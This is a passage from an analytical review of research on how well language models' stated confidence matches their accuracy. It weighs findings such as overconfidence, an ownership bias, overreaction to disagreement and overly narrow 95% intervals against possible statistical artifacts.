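| SAT reading questions | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 points |

Weighted by the number of questions, these figures average 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the headline numbers, but the gap between them is still nine points. The size of the gap depends on the mix of questions. If the six sets counted equally, it would be seven points, and a study that used only SciQ and the SAT would have found underconfidence.

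Scoring the highest-rated option directly affects only the logic puzzles, SciQ and the SAT, where models rated several options. Across these 1,254 questions, average confidence was four points below accuracy, so this artifact did not create the overall gap. In BoolQ, a model gave one answer and one probability, but it might have compared "true" and "false" internally and picked the one that random error favoured. If the better answer is right 80% of the time, this error would need a standard deviation of about 24 points to add nine points of overconfidence. Xia and colleagues measured variation of 1 to 2 points when they repeated a question or reworded the instruction.

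Choosing an answer can't have caused the 17-point gap on HaluEval, because the answers were supplied. About half of them were false, so errors at the two ends of the scale also roughly cancel. But the prompt told the models that they had written the answer themselves, and later experiments show that this can raise confidence a good deal. Average confidence also differed enormously between models. It was 54% for GPT-o3, which is almost exactly right, and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. Without HaluEval, the overall gap falls to about six points.

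Wrong answer keys could explain part of the BoolQ gap. Eight of the eleven models scored between 83% and 86%, perhaps because they all lost marks on the same questions. Those questions may have wrong keys, or they may just be hard. If 5% of the keys were wrong, correcting them would reduce the BoolQ gap from about ten points to seven, and the overall gap from nine to between seven and eight.

The underconfidence on the SAT also remains. Response error can lower average confidence because reports are capped at 100%, but it would need a standard deviation of nearly 40 points to bring the average 12 points below an accuracy of 94%.

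All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, so the nine points do not describe current models. On the 99 trivia questions of Meyer and colleagues, a small and fairly easy test, the newer DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no more calibration error than chance could produce when they stated their confidence with the answer.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports a far larger gap, of 60 to 78 points, in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro questions with ten options, they were right 16% to 29% of the time and stated average confidences of roughly 85% to 98%. Two kinds of error could have inflated the gap:

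- Some replies contained no readable confidence. The audit used only prompts for which at least 80% of replies did. If a fifth of the replies were missing and would all have stated 0%, the smallest gap would still be about 43 points.
- The scoring rule may have rejected right answers. On another test, it cut average accuracy from 80% to 14% when models explained their reasoning first, because it looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. If it had missed half of the right answers on MMLU-Pro, the gaps would still be about 31 to 63 points.

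Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points higher than the token probability of the same answers. This comparison doesn't use the marks, so scoring errors can't affect it. These small models therefore really are overconfident, although the exact amount is uncertain.

### The same answer from the model or the user

Comparisons that change only one thing about the same answer avoid most of these problems. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed an answer in either the model's turn or the user's turn of a chat, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. They tested every option of each MMLU question, so most of the answers in the model's turn were ones it would not have chosen.

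The table shows the increase in confidence, in percentage points, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The first four rows are averages over six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the answer being true. The last column is based on phrases such as "somewhat high", converted into numbers.

| Test | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
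|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

Both conditions use the same question, answer and grade, so outcome noise, grading error and the choice of questions cancel out. Random error could raise average confidence in options that a model judges almost impossible, because those ratings can only err upward. But P(True) also rose, and it is computed directly from the token probabilities, with no random draw.

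The cause is less certain. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". When Meyer and colleagues reworded a request for confidence, the reported confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, less than most of the differences in the table. The effect also varied between models. For stated percentages on MMLU, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an ownership bias and point out that a tendency to agree with the user would have had the opposite effect.

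Exactly one of the four options is right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. For answers in the user's turn, the average total was 135% with P(True) and 243% with stated percentages. For answers in the model's turn, the totals were 198% and 315%.

Response error can raise such a total, but not above 200% if the underlying judgments add up to 100% and the errors are symmetric, equally large for every option and cut off at 0% and 100%. The cut-offs pull each average toward 50% but never past it. If all four judgments are below 50%, each average stays below 50% and the total below 200%. If one judgment is above 50%, the cut-offs lower its average while raising the others, and the total still cannot exceed 200%. No amount of such noise could produce totals of 243% and 315%.

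A more plausible cause is that the models judge each option separately and give too little weight to the alternatives, like the judge in McKenzie's simulation. Averaging repeated replies would not remove this inconsistency, just as it did not remove the incoherence Potash found in some newer models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the six models before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They used token probabilities and scored all four options. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 after tuning, and to 0.22 when they also used the chat format. Response error cannot explain the rise, because token probabilities involve no random draw. Harder questions cannot explain it either, because accuracy rose slightly.

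### Hidden answers and unwelcome advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model, unlike most people, doesn't remember its first answer to a question unless that answer appears in its prompt. The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which chose between two latitudes for a city. They measured its confidence from token probabilities, after rescaling them to match its accuracy as closely as possible.

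In a second prompt, the model saw either its first answer or a placeholder. The prompt also described advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was hidden. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could pair every question with every kind of advice. They used 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

They compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal observer who applies Bayes' theorem. If the initial confidence is *c* and an adviser with accuracy *r* disagrees, the ideal final confidence is

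$$c'=\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r)+(1-c)r}.$$

If the model starts with 80% confidence and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, that should fall to 63%. If the advice is hidden, the model's confidence should not change. The table gives the average difference from the ideal observer.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0 points | +21 points |
| Agrees | +5 points | +9 points |
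| Disagrees | −30 points | +9 points |

The top-left cell measures the effect of noise in this design. The model's first choice is the option it gave the higher probability, so random error would make that probability too high on average, and it would fall when the model was given the question again. It didn't fall, so the 21-point rise in the next cell must come from showing the answer. Outcome noise and grading error don't affect the result, because the benchmark is the model's initial confidence, not whether the answer was right. The choice of bins doesn't matter either, because the score averages signed differences and so equals the difference between two means.

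In a version with trivially easy questions, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, so it was not simply copying its first answer.

The finding that models react too strongly to disagreement depends more on the benchmark, a formula that assumes the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. The prompt described an adviser with the same training data as the model, which would probably make some of the same mistakes. Accounting for this would make the ideal drop in confidence smaller when the model's confidence is higher than the adviser's accuracy, and larger when it is lower.

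The advice with 50% accuracy avoids this complication. With two options, such advice is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect. Yet when the first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%. Gemma therefore does overreact to criticism.

Kumaran and colleagues found the same resistance to changing a visible answer in Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They also found the overreaction in the first two, but could not obtain token probabilities from o1-preview. These models are now old, and only repeating the experiment could show whether current ones behave the same way.

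### Lowering confidence inside the model

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B that are responsible for high stated confidence. If that confidence were only noise, no particular part would be responsible for it. Each model answered a question and then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one in the model's turn and traced which internal components changed the preference for high numbers over low ones.

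They then altered the ten most important components while the model was stating its confidence. In one version, they replaced each component's output with an average from the runs with substituted answers. In the other, called steering, they subtracted part of the typical difference between the original and the substituted runs. The table gives the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions.

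| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering at half strength | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Overwriting | 0.018 | 0.161 |

The answers and their marks stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the altered components. With so many questions, chance adds less than 0.01 to ECE. The researchers also tested the interventions on the full question set, not just the confidently wrong answers they had used to find the components.

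Overwriting had the lower ECE but the higher Brier score, so a lower ECE does not mean that the model became better at recognising its mistakes. Overall accuracy is the same in both rows, so overwriting, the most complete correction of the bias, must have discarded useful information and reduced resolution by at least about 0.015. For the same model and questions, Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to the stated numbers, reached an ECE of 0.008 without changing the model's internals.

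A control experiment also suggests that the components do not detect errors. Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's confidently wrong answers with other answers. The preference for high numbers fell by 8.5 units when the substitute was the correct answer, 8.2 when it was another name for the correct answer, 7.7 when it was a different plausible wrong answer and 8.7 when it was unrelated. The selection of cases may have contributed to this pattern, because the researchers chose answers for which the correct substitute sharply lowered confidence. The model was therefore probably unusually confident in the originals, and almost any substitute would have lowered its confidence.

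The interventions worked less well on MMLU. Overwriting barely changed Llama's ECE, from 0.171 to 0.166, although the best steering strength reduced it to 0.074. On a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering cut the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. The experiments are good evidence that specific components push stated confidence upward in these small models, but they did not include any large models.

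### Whether models know their own limits

A model's prediction of whether it can solve a problem may reflect how hard the problem is for language models in general, but not that model's own ability to solve it. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether the predictions of 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reflected each model's own ability. They asked each model to answer yes or no to whether it could solve a problem. When two models gave different answers, they checked whether the model that said yes was more likely to succeed.

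The relation was very weak. The rank correlation, which can range from −1 to 1, averaged 0.037 over pairs of models for factual questions and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. It averaged 0.072 on another set of mathematics problems, but mostly because reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. The other correlations disappeared when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy.

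Noise is a serious problem for this test, because it weakens correlations and the test relies on differences between models. If each model's confidence has reliability ρ, and two models' confidences correlate at *r*, the reliability of the difference between them is

$$\rho_D=\frac{\rho-r}{1-r}.$$

Subtracting one model's confidence from the other's removes most of what they share and keeps the random error of both. With a reliability of 0.8 for each model's confidence and a correlation of 0.7 between them, only a third of the variance in the difference is real. If the difference in their performance were equally unreliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between the two differences would appear as about 0.10. A single yes or no discards still more information, so models could have modest private knowledge that this method would barely detect.

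Moran and Whiting addressed part of the problem by asking one or two models per test the same question 20 times. They compared how well the model's own share of yes answers and the share among all 20 models predicted whether the model would succeed. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Test | Model | Its own answers | All models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
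| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| Factual questions | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| Factual questions | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

The group predicted a model's success better than the model itself in six of the seven cases. Variation between runs does not explain this, because repetition removes it. But averaging over 20 models also cancels stable errors that differ between them, which repeating one model's answer cannot do. The group can therefore predict better even if each model has some private knowledge. A sharper test would combine both predictors and check whether adding the model's own answers makes the group's predictions more accurate.

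Another of their results has a partly statistical explanation. On factual questions, the models' measured confidence on each question correlated at 0.59 with their measured performance on it. The correlation fell to 0.23 when the researchers dropped questions on which nearly all models agreed. Dropping these questions removes the easiest and hardest ones, and the narrower range of difficulty lowers the correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same. Halving the range would reduce 0.59 to about 0.34.

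There is good evidence that much of a language model's confidence, at least on factual questions, reflects how difficult the questions are for models in general. There is much weaker evidence that its confidence reflects nothing about that model's own particular limits.

### Intervals that are too narrow

A researcher can ask a model for a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time, instead of asking for the probability of an answer. Random error in the width of the range lowers this coverage even if the average width is right, because narrowing a range reduces coverage more than widening it by the same amount increases it. Suppose the errors in a model's estimates are normally distributed, and half its ranges are 50% too narrow while the other half are 50% too wide. The narrow ranges contain the true value 67% of the time and the wide ones 99.7%, so overall coverage is 83%.

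Psychologists have found that people are overconfident in such tasks partly because the widths of their intervals vary, but mainly because the intervals are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about survey results, public health and jobs, and reports coverage of 9% to 44%. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 42.6%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 9.5%. Giving the models more time to reason made no consistent difference.

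Variation in interval width alone cannot explain these figures. Suppose half the intervals were at least as wide as they needed to be. If the errors in width were unrelated to the errors in the estimates, that half would contain the truth at least 95% of the time. Overall coverage would be at least 47.5%, however much the widths varied, but even the best result was lower. If the errors in the estimates are normally distributed and the widths do not vary, coverage of 44% means that the intervals were about 30% as wide as necessary, and coverage of 9% means that they were about 6% as wide as necessary.

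The "true" values also contain error, because they come from surveys. If 30% of 500 respondents have a trait, the survey figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The models' errors were usually larger. Claude Opus 4.5 had a median error of about 23% of the true value, or 7 points when the true value is 30%, and several models had median errors above 60%.

The wording of the request is a more serious concern. One of the questions asked for the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious and "a 95% confidence interval". For a survey result, that phrase normally refers to sampling error, which is small in a large survey. A model that interpreted it this way would give a narrow interval even if it was very unsure of the percentage. Researchers could test how much of the problem comes from the wording by asking instead for a range that the model is 95% sure contains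 the survey's figure.

The paper also used 30% of the answers to widen the intervals, and coverage on the remaining answers rose to near 95% in most cases. This helps anyone who needs reliable intervals, but it doesn't show whether the original ones were narrow because of overconfidence, noise or a misunderstanding, since widening would work in each case.

### The findings compared

The table also includes two results from earlier, the LifeEval slopes and the calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam.

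| Finding | Possible artifact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence is nine points above accuracy | Scoring the highest-rated option, wrong answer keys | Mostly real for these 2024 and 2025 models, but the size depends on the mix of questions |
| Small models are overconfident by 60 to 78 points | Unreadable replies, faulty scoring | Real and large, though the exact size is uncertain |
| Chat models' overconfidence grows with difficulty in LifeEval | Ends of the scale | Mostly real; the smallest slopes among reasoning models could be artifacts |
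| Calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam are very large | Removal of questions that models got right | Cannot be applied to ordinary questions |
| Models are more confident in an answer presented as their own | Slightly different wording | Real, but ownership may not be the whole cause |
| Confidence in exclusive options adds up to far more than 100% | Ends of the scale | Real; such noise cannot push the total above 200% |
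| Seeing its first answer makes a model more confident | A second look at a noisy first choice | Real in the models tested, which date from 2024 and 2025 |
| Models overreact to disagreement | Mistakes shared with the adviser | Real in Gemma 3 12B, though its size depends on the benchmark |
| Specific components raise stated confidence | Selection of confidently wrong answers | Real in small models, but removing the bias doesn't improve error detection |
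| Models do not know their own particular limits | Noise in differences between models | Unproven |
| 95% intervals contain the truth 9% to 44% of the time | Variable width, ambiguous request | Too narrow for noise alone, but the wording may be partly responsible |
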